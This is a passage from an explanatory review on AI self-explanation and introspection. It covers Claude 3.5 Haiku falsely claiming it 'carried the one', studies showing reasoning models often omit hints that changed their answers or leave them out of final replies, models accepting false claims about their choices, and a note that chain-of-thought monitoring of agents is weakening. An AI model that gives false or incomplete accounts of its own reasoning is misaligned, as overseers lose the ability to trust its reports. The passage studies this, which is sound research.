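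Read literally as a statement of where the spotlight was, the square was often false, yet the agent tracked the ball as well as one with an exact copy. The picture made up for the square's imprecision. A network given only the picture could locate the spotlight 60% of the time, and adding the square raised this to 81%. Piefke and colleagues describe the schema as giving the agent hints. An agent that couldn't see the clean patch might have needed something closer to an exact copy.

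This is the best evidence from these two studies that an imprecise self-model can be enough for control. It is unclear, though, whether the self-model was distorted, because the square's position is false only if the square is supposed to mark the spotlight's position. The agent may have been using the square as a code, in which two columns to the left meant something other than "two columns to the left".

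The schema's usefulness depended on the amount of noise. Piefke and colleagues trained agents with none of the pixels noisy, all of them noisy, and three levels in between. Scrambling the square hurt performance most when half the pixels were noisy, and less at either extreme. With maximum noise, every pixel outside the spotlight is black, so the spotlight is obvious. With no noise, the ball is in plain view, and an agent that keeps its spotlight on the ball can presumably use the ball's position to locate the spotlight. The schema helped most when the agent had trouble telling from the picture where its spotlight was, roughly as we would expect from control theory.

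At maximum noise, scrambling the square's movements barely hurt the agent, but the square still carried more information about the spotlight than a randomly moving square did. A researcher who only read the spotlight's position off the square would have found an attention schema and might have assumed that the agent needed it. Being able to read a state from part of a system doesn't show that the system makes much use of that part.

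Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level, which limits how far we can generalise from the study. Their margins of error, such as 3.70 to 3.79 for the main tracking score, come from repeated games by the same agent, so they don't show whether another agent would have learned a similar schema. The curve relating usefulness to noise has just five points and could look different with other starting weights.

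The researchers also helped the agent considerably by giving it a square that was the same size as the spotlight, started in the same place and could make only three moves. Piefke and colleagues say the next step is to give an agent an unstructured resource and see whether a schema still emerges. The square may also have served as a memory, since its position carried over from one timestep to the next and the agent had no record of earlier frames. The researchers suggest that an agent with a proper memory, or a larger network, might find its spotlight from the picture more easily and need the schema less.

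Tracking one ball down a small grid is also far simpler than what a brain does with attention. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), however, extends the approach to agents that must coordinate.

### Attention without awareness in people

Experimenters cannot remove a person's attention schema, either temporarily or throughout development, so they hide a stimulus from awareness and measure how well people control the attention it attracts. Like McCormick's experiment, this tests the schema only if awareness is the schema's depiction of attention.

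Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020), in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, had people look at the centre of a screen while a ring, the cue, flashed for 35 milliseconds at one of ten places. A grid of black rings then appeared, and half a second after the cue, a slanted line, the target, appeared inside one of them. People pressed a key to show which way it slanted. For each person, the target appeared on one particular side of the cue in 70% of trials, on the other side in 15%, and at the cue's position in 15%. The experimenters didn't mention this pattern, and when they asked afterwards, nobody had noticed it.

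One group of 25 people saw a red cue. They responded 10.43 milliseconds faster when the target was on the likely side than on the unlikely side, so their attention had learned to shift to the likely side. Another group of 27 had a black cue, which black rings hid from them. They were only 3.78 milliseconds faster on the likely side, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But they were 7.43 milliseconds faster when the target appeared where the cue had been, so the hidden cue still drew their attention. Neither group knew the pattern, so a conscious strategy can't explain why only the first showed a clear shift. Attention schema theory predicts this result because, if the schema fails to register that the cue has caught someone's attention, the brain has no starting point from which to shift it.

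The results don't establish that the effects in the two groups differ, even though only one was statistically significant. The gap between them is 6.65 milliseconds, and the standard errors that Wilterson and colleagues report imply an uncertainty of about 5.2 milliseconds in that gap, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

In a longer version of the experiment, another 36 people did 600 trials with the hidden cue, three times as many as before. They showed no clear shift for the first 500 trials, but in the last hundred they were 10.70 milliseconds faster on the likely side, about the same advantage that people who saw the cue had shown within 200 trials. They said they hadn't noticed the cue. If that is right, people can learn this kind of control without awareness, but much more slowly. Wilterson and colleagues suggest that there may be a fast kind of learning that uses a model of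 attention and a slow kind that doesn't, but they say the evidence for this is only suggestive.

The main objection to treating such experiments as support for the theory is that people may do worse with an unseen stimulus because their brains have less information about it, as Thorat and Chopra (2026) explain in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*. Graziano himself concedes that hiding a stimulus usually means changing it. A red ring stands out among black rings more than a black one does, so the hidden cue may have left a weaker trace of its location. The evidence on this conflicts. The cue's pull on attention was 7.43 milliseconds when it was hidden and 13.83 when it was visible, which suggests that the hidden cue gave a weaker signal. But in an earlier experiment, where people saw the cue and knew the pattern, the pull was only 7.29 milliseconds.

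Some experiments have found effects that a weaker signal wouldn't obviously produce. *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention* (Webb, Kean and Graziano, 2016) measured how strongly a brief white spot held attention at five moments over about half a second. The spot's hold stayed fairly steady when people saw it, but fluctuated when a ring appeared just afterward and hid it. At 270 milliseconds after the spot appeared, the hidden spot held attention more strongly than the visible one. If the hidden spot were just a weaker signal, we would expect it to hold attention less throughout. But the fluctuation is hard to interpret because each moment was tested on a different group of 15 people. Graziano and Webb also cite a 2006 study by Tsushima and colleagues, in which clearly visible dots disrupted a letter task most when too few of them moved together for people to notice the shared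 motion.

Thorat and Chopra think that reversals like these rule out only the simplest version of the objection. A strong signal might trigger a process that suppresses distractions, while a weak one might not. If strong signals also tend to produce awareness, awareness and good control would occur together even if awareness contributed nothing to the control. A better experiment would compare seen and unseen stimuli that people can identify equally well when asked directly. A difference in control would then be less likely to come from a difference in information, though the experiment still wouldn't prove that awareness was the cause. Despite these reservations, Thorat and Chopra conclude from their review of the evidence that awareness is linked more clearly to the control of attention than to anything else.

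Researchers also disagree about how much control people lose. Prasad and Mishra (2019), in *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues*, review experiments on whether people's goals affect which unseen cues attract their attention, and find mixed results. In one, by Ansorge, Kiss and Eimer, people looked for a target of a certain colour, and unseen cues of that colour attracted their attention. But every cue had the target's colour, so a cue of another colour might have done the same. In another, by Weichselbaum and colleagues, unseen cues slowed people's eye movements whether or not they matched the target's contrast with the background, which suggests that goals made no difference.

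Prasad and Mishra discuss a proposal that could reconcile some of these findings. People may be able to set their attention in advance to favour certain stimuli, seen or unseen, but be unable to adjust it in response to something they haven't seen. This would fit attention schema theory quite well. Someone can prepare to look for red without keeping track of where their attention is, but they need to register that their attention has gone to a distraction before they can pull it away. It is harder for the proposal to explain how some people learned to use the hidden cue after 500 trials. The cue's position changed from trial to trial, so they couldn't have set their attention in advance to the right part of the screen.

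## Comparing a model's stated method with the method it used

The agent in the ball game could track the ball with the help of a square that was often in the wrong place. An error in a self-explanation is harder to excuse, because the explanation is a statement about which steps the model took. To check a model's statement that it "carried the one", we have to find out how it did the sum. Researchers have both the explanation and a fairly detailed picture of the mechanism for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

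### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) traced the two paths of the calculation through the model's features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept.

In the path that estimates the size of the sum, the number 59 activates a feature for "add something near 57". That feature activates another for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a third for "the sum is near 92". The numbers in these labels are rough because each feature responds to a range of values.

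In the path that works out the last digit, 59 also activates a feature for numbers ending in 9. That feature and the 6 in 36 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The two paths produce the answer only in combination. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. The estimate can therefore be off by as much as 4 and the answer will still be correct.

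The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it in text that doesn't mention addition. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

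Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same features as before, so the conversation hadn't made the model switch to the schoolbook method.

### What the tracing can miss

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so looking at neurons one by one reveals little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, which imitates the parts of Claude that process each position in the text separately, using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features affected each other and the output, discarded weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting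 diagram is a hypothesis about Claude, and they tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

The replacement model is an imperfect copy and could produce the same output in a different way. It also uses Claude's attention patterns without showing how they arose, so the diagram would omit a step that worked by redirecting attention. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Anthropic says the analysis takes a few hours of work even for a prompt of tens of words.

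The absence of a carried 1 from the diagram therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model never carries. Interventions provide further evidence. If the model carried, its tens digit would depend on the ones column, where the carried 1 comes from. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the features for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact, as we would expect if the two paths are separate.

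After this change, the model answered 98, which doesn't settle which method it used, because carrying also gives 98 for 39 + 59. Suppressing the 9 instead produced 91, although adding 6 to itself would suggest 92. A sharper test would be to replace the feature for 6 and 9 with one for digits that need no carry, such as 2 and 1. A model that carries should then lose the carried 1 and answer 83, while one that combines "near 92" with "ends in 3" should answer 93.

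Other models may add in other ways. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a component of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that represents each number as positions on several circles. Each circle tracks the remainder after division by a different number. To add 6 and 8, the component computes the sum's remainders, including 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 10, which together identify 14. The model also uses this component for dates. It finds the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6, then converting 14 to February. To change the model's answers, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and they call their account incomplete.

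*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that the models it covers have separate circuits for separate digit positions, which would make "I added the ones" more accurate for them. It notes that researchers still have no unified account of how language models do basic arithmetic. The same statement about carrying could be false for one model and nearly true for another.

### Omission, distortion and the case for the defence

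Claude's explanation is partly right. Claude did combine the 6 and the 9, although the circuit seems to produce "ends in 5" rather than 15. The carried 1 and the sum 3 + 5 + 1 are distortions, because the traced circuit contains neither step and computes the size of the total in another way.

Claude's explanation is false because it gives the wrong mechanism, not because it is short. The attention schema, by contrast, doesn't give a mechanism. "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately" is shorter than Claude's explanation and leaves out features and layers, but a reader could correctly predict from it that disturbing the last digit wouldn't change the estimate. Checking the sum wouldn't reveal Claude's mistake, since both methods give 95.

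"How did you get that?" is often a request for a justification. A teacher who asks a pupil this wants working that shows the answer is right, and the carrying procedure provides it. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 might explain it by adding up seven eights, and few people would call this a lie. Claude may likewise have been describing how to do such a sum on paper.

But under this defence, the explanation is not evidence about what the model did. Claude could give the same justification if it had memorised the answer, used circles or guessed. The justification also wouldn't help anyone predict the model's mistakes. A person who carries is most likely to slip on sums that need a carry, whereas the traced circuit should go wrong when its estimate is too far off, whether or not the sum needs a carry. Claude also wrote "I added" and "carried", which most readers would take as an account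 of what happened. "You can check it by adding the ones and carrying the 1" would have given the same justification without making a false claim about how Claude got the answer.

### Whether the case is typical

Some models take the steps that a person would expect. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so if the model explained only that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, its explanation would be true but incomplete. In another case, the model wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number. The researchers found no sign of a calculation, though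 their method could have missed one.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared written working with internal method on a larger scale, using three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. In one task, the models multiplied two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and adding them. For 23 × 47, these are 161 and 920, which make 1,081. The researchers altered one partial product by up to 9 and had the model write the total again. If 161 becomes 165, a model that is adding the written numbers should answer 1,085, while one that is recalling the answer will still write 1,081. The researchers used the results to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether it is adding or recalling.

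The probe indicated that Qwen3 wrote consistent working but got its answer by recall in 23.6% of problems, compared with 15.8% for Gemma 2. Llama 3.1 more often based its total on the partial products but added them up wrongly, which happened in 26.2% of cases. Overall, the written working matched the internal method in 66% to 78% of problems, depending on the model.

The match was worse on questions such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?" A model can first identify Justin Bieber and then his mother, or it can go straight to the answer. In 32% to 54% of cases, the model named an intermediate person in its text, though not always the right one, and the probe did not detect that person in its activations. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models were taking shortcuts. But the probe examined only two positions in the text, so some models may have represented the person elsewhere.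 The probes were also right only 83% to 91% of the time on new examples, so some of the apparent mismatches will be probe errors.

### Tasks with no ready-made explanation

A model can explain arithmetic without knowing its own method because it has read many human explanations, but it has none to copy when it learns an unfamiliar task. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) describes experiments based on this idea with Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The researchers trained the models on four tasks without letting them write out any reasoning, then asked them to explain their answers. In a separate conversation, they asked the models for the rules of each task except chess. Another model, which had the correct rules, graded the replies.

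One task gave the model two tables and two Greek letters. Suppose the letters are alpha and delta, the first table matches alpha with 9 and delta with 4, and the second matches 5 with green. The right answer is green, because 9 − 4 = 5. The instructions never mentioned subtraction. The tables changed every time, so the model couldn't memorise the colours, and a model that got the answers right was very likely subtracting or doing something equivalent.

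Another task was an invented game called Hot Square Capture, in which two pieces move around a 4 by 4 board. A piece can capture its opponent only from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. The remaining tasks were solving easy chess puzzles and sorting numbers into increasing order.

The models became more accurate at all four tasks, but their explanations for chess and Hot Square Capture did not improve. They made up rules, such as one that required the square between the two pieces to be hot. They could usually explain the sorting task, but a model that has just written 3, 8, 15 can see the rule in its own answer. Even then, a model sometimes said it had sorted the numbers alphabetically.

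The researchers also tried a version of the table task that used addition instead of subtraction. After training, the model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before training. Without that comparison, the researchers could have taken its correct guesses as evidence of self-knowledge.

Letting the models reason in writing didn't solve the problem. Both learned to play Hot Square Capture while writing incoherent reasoning about the rules. Afterwards, Llama stated false rules, and gpt-oss-20b kept saying it didn't know the game.

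These experiments asked for something fairly easy, since stating the rules of a game requires less than describing how one picks a move. But both models are small, and their training was so narrow that they did notably worse on slight variations of the tasks. The long chess training also damaged their general ability to talk about chess, so a bad explanation of a move may not show a specific lack of self-knowledge. The results contrast with those of Betley and colleagues, whose models could describe habits they had learned. One reader of the experiments suggested that a habit such as taking risks fits a familiar type of person, which a model can recognise and describe, while subtracting Greek letters does not.

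### A poem and a temperature setting

A model's description of its method may be accurate even if the method played no part in producing the description. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call a self-report introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. They apply this definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models.

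In the first case, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. It listed six stages, from brainstorming to revision, and said it had read the poem aloud several times. That last claim is plainly false, but others are harder to judge. For example, "I started by thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could loosely describe activity in the network that represents elephants. They still don't consider the account introspection, because they think Gemini was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

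An imitation of this kind can be right by accident. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhymes in about half the poems they examined. For example, before it wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", it had active features for "rabbit" and "habit". If Claude said that it chose the rhyming word first, it would sometimes be correct. But it might say so only because human poets say it, in which case it would say the same about the poems it hadn't planned.

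The second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Each token's score is divided by the temperature before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If two tokens score 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one has a probability of about 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 79% at 1.5. A higher temperature therefore produces more surprising text. The user sets the temperature, and the model has no direct access to it.

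When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and concluded that its temperature was low. At 1.5, it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and concluded that its temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, and the model's reasoning about the sentence led to its report.

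Gemini wasn't always right, and the examples were not meant to measure its accuracy. Anyone who read the sentence could have made the same inference, so Gemini had no advantage over an outsider. Unlike some people, Comșa and Shanahan deliberately don't require such an advantage for introspection, because on some accounts people also learn about their own minds by interpreting what they do. But this kind of inference works only for properties that affect the text. The answer "95" looks the same however the model arrived at it, so Claude couldn't have worked out its method by rereading its answer.

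### How well people explain themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. On this view, someone who explains a choice usually relies on a theory about what would plausibly cause it, and the explanation is right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

In a well-known study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. *Stranger than Fiction* treats such answers as confabulation: answering a question, with no intention to deceive, when one should have said "I don't know".

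In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, cues like this raised the frequency of the expected word from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and gave reasons such as their mother using Tide. When asked directly whether the pairs had affected them, about a third said they probably had. For some words, though, far more students reported being influenced than could have been.

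Nisbett and Wilson also describe earlier work by Latané and Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. The participants denied that the others had affected them. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. Both groups may have been using the same theory of human behaviour. Similarly, anyone who had never seen Claude's circuit would probably guess that it carried the one.

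*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes this argument, objecting that the original review was selective and that people may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. It also argues that agreement between participants and observers is poor evidence that participants lack access to their own minds, because two people can give the same answer for different reasons. Nisbett and Wilson themselves say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although most of their predictions about what would influence people also failed.

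A shopper who said that the last pair of stockings felt softer may also have been reporting a real impression. If being last made the pair seem softer, the shopper was right about the impression but unaware of its cause. And people can report some processes quite well. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* gives the steps of mental arithmetic as an example of something people can consciously follow and describe, so Claude failed in an area where people tend to do well.

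Choice blindness seems to show a more basic failure, in which people defend choices they never made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other face. They failed to report 87% of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the face they had rejected had.

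People may notice a swap without mentioning it, so their silence is a poor measure of what they noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports a computer version of the experiment, with 41 people and 8 swaps each. It used no card trick and showed the picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation. People reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately, and 92.1% once the count included those they identified after learning about the manipulation. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned, which suggests that they noticed at the time. Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. The longer viewing time probably made the swaps easier to spot than in the original experiment.

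Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test on fifteen language models. Each model chose the better of two texts and explained why, and was then told that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4.1% to 33% of the time. But the models could find their original choice by rereading the conversation. When Wu had them state their choice without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its original choice remained in the conversation. Six models still caught nearly all the false statements.

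Wu also told the models correctly what they had chosen but pressured them to change their choices. A typical model did so about 91% of the time. A model that defends a choice it didn't make may have missed the swap, or it may just be going along with it, like the people who assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

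## Checking whether stated reasons predict behaviour

Claude's false claim that it carried the one would probably mislead anyone trying to predict its mistakes. A reader can test a model's self-explanation without looking inside the network, by using it to predict the model's behaviour. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, the reader can predict its answer for a younger patient and then ask the model about that patient. The explanation is useful to the reader if such predictions are more accurate with it than without it.

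### Measuring the gain

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual test, which has two rounds. In the first, a person or another language model sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicts how the model will answer the changed version. In the second, the predictor also sees the model's explanation of its original answer.

The first round is necessary because a predictor can often guess correctly from general knowledge, and the explanation then deserves no credit. Asking people whether an explanation sounds right is no substitute for testing how well it predicts behaviour. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a 2023 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it predicted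 the model's behaviour.

Suppose a predictor gets 60 of 100 changed questions right without a model's explanation and 75 with it. The explanation raises accuracy by 15 percentage points out of a possible 40, or 37.5% of the possible improvement. Now suppose a different model, which gave the same original answer, writes its own explanation, and the predictor gets 74 right with that. The first model's explanation is still useful, but 14 of its 15 points were available from a model with no special knowledge of the first. At most one point comes from self-knowledge, and a difference of one answer in a hundred could easily be luck.

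An explanation borrowed from another model can help a predictor because models that agree on an answer often have similar reasons for it. If two models diagnose heart disease, the predictor can probably learn something about one from the other's remarks about chest pain and age.

### Results for recent models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models. They used seven sets of real records, most of which describe people, and turned each record into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The changed question came from another record in the same set that differed in at most two details. There were 7,000 pairs of questions. Five models acted as predictors, four of which were also among the 18. The measure is the one in the example:

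share of possible improvement = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

The score is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they make no difference and negative if they make the predictions worse. The table gives results for six of the models, averaged over the predictors.

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of possible improvement |
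|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models' explanations helped on average. Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did slightly better than the largest commercial models. Longer reasoning before answering made little difference.

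Mayne and colleagues also ran the comparison with borrowed explanations, using the top three models from each of five families. For GPT-5 models, their own explanations gave 35.9% of the possible improvement, and explanations borrowed from other families gave 31.7%. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%. Across the five families, a borrowed explanation gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit of the model's own, so the real results look similar to the constructed example. The advantage of a model's own explanations is small but too consistent to attribute to chance.

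Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. The advantage can also be explained without self-inspection. A model that has learned to treat age as a major risk for heart disease will both rely on age and mention it. Another model may reach the same diagnosis while giving more weight to chest pain, so its explanation will not describe how the first model weighs the evidence. The other models were explaining their own answers, and had not studied the first model's behaviour and tried to account for it.

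Part of the gain also seems to come from correcting the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often the model would change its answer. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Any text that makes the original answer look well supported might reduce this error. The two strongest predictors showed less of this tendency, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

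The averages include some bad failures. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected it to continue straight again. On these moral dilemmas, the explanations produced only 6.0% of the possible improvement in prediction, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions substantially worse.

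Medical records suit this test because each question, unlike an ordinary conversation, lists the few details that could matter. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations for surprising behaviour, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. A good explanation of the behaviour would let a reader predict the effect of such edits. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

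Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations from such investigations and gave the models' new explanations to predictors. The explanations helped weak predictors, but strong predictors would have done better with the conversation alone. They were misled because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

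The researchers also gave a strong predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools that describe a model's activations, but none improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the relevant detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool, which describes activations in ordinary sentences, explicitly stated that the detail caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the prompt edits that changed the behaviour. An accurate list of what is active in a network may therefore not be enough to predict what would happen if the prompt were different.

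### Planted hints

In another test, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the experimenter can check whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the hint. A reader who knows about the hint can predict that removing it will change the answer back.

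Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and found that hints changed the answers of models whose reasoning never mentioned the hints. Those models had not been trained to reason at length. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which have had this training, mention hints more often than the seven ordinary models it tested, which rarely did. Even so, in Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

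Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended Anthropic's test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

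The kind of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

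Models reported hints most often when the hints involved breaking rules and least often when they applied social pressure. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reader who had only seen the model report harmful hints could trust it far too much.

The higher figures don't establish that models became more candid between 2025 and 2026, because Young also got a higher figure for a model that Anthropic had tested: 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Anthropic's 39%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge counted more responses as acknowledgements, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. The choice of judge matters a great deal. A second scoring method, which looked for keywords first and asked a panel of models about the unclear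 cases, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, presumably because a model can easily mention a professor without saying that it is relying on the professor for its answer.

How often models mention a hint depends even more on whether one checks their reasoning or their final answers. Young used a simple search for words such as "professor" or "grader" and found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classifies 10,506 influenced cases by where the hint appeared. It appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of them and only in the answer in 0.5%.

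Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they have recognised, but some of it may be omission because the replies were short. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that gives a letter and a sentence of justification leaves out almost everything in the reasoning, including the hint. Even so, if that sentence presents some other reason as decisive, a reader who sees only the reply will be misled.

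A high score on this test is also easier to get than it sounds, because the test counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer. A model that said every hint had influenced its answer would score 100%, but its reasoning would not help readers tell which hints mattered. Mayne and colleagues raise a different problem, that newer models are less easily swayed by hints. If a model ignores the hints, it has no influence to acknowledge, and the test cannot measure how well it explains the answers it gives for other reasons.

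Written reasoning also helps people monitor AI agents while they work. Usually, another model reads the reasoning along with the agent's actions. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

A hint is either mentioned or not, but most decisions depend on several things to different degrees. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can say how much each one counts. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character a random weight between −100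 and +100 for every attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher score,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value for that attribute, adjusted to a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the two condos differ only in these attributes. The first has values of 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area, so it scores 72 − 20 = 52. The second has 0.6 for height and 0.1 for area, so it scores 48 − 4 = 44. Macbeth takes the first. The models saw 50 such choices for each character but never saw the weights.

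The researchers then had the models make new choices and worked out from these which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights. They measured the match between the stated weights and those used as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

The stated weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the actual ones for GPT-4o, and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original versions of the two models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

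Next, the researchers trained the models to report weights correctly for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested preferences that nobody had trained into the models, by asking about 100 new characters and kinds of decision, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose.

| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, before training in self-report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
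| Trained preferences, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

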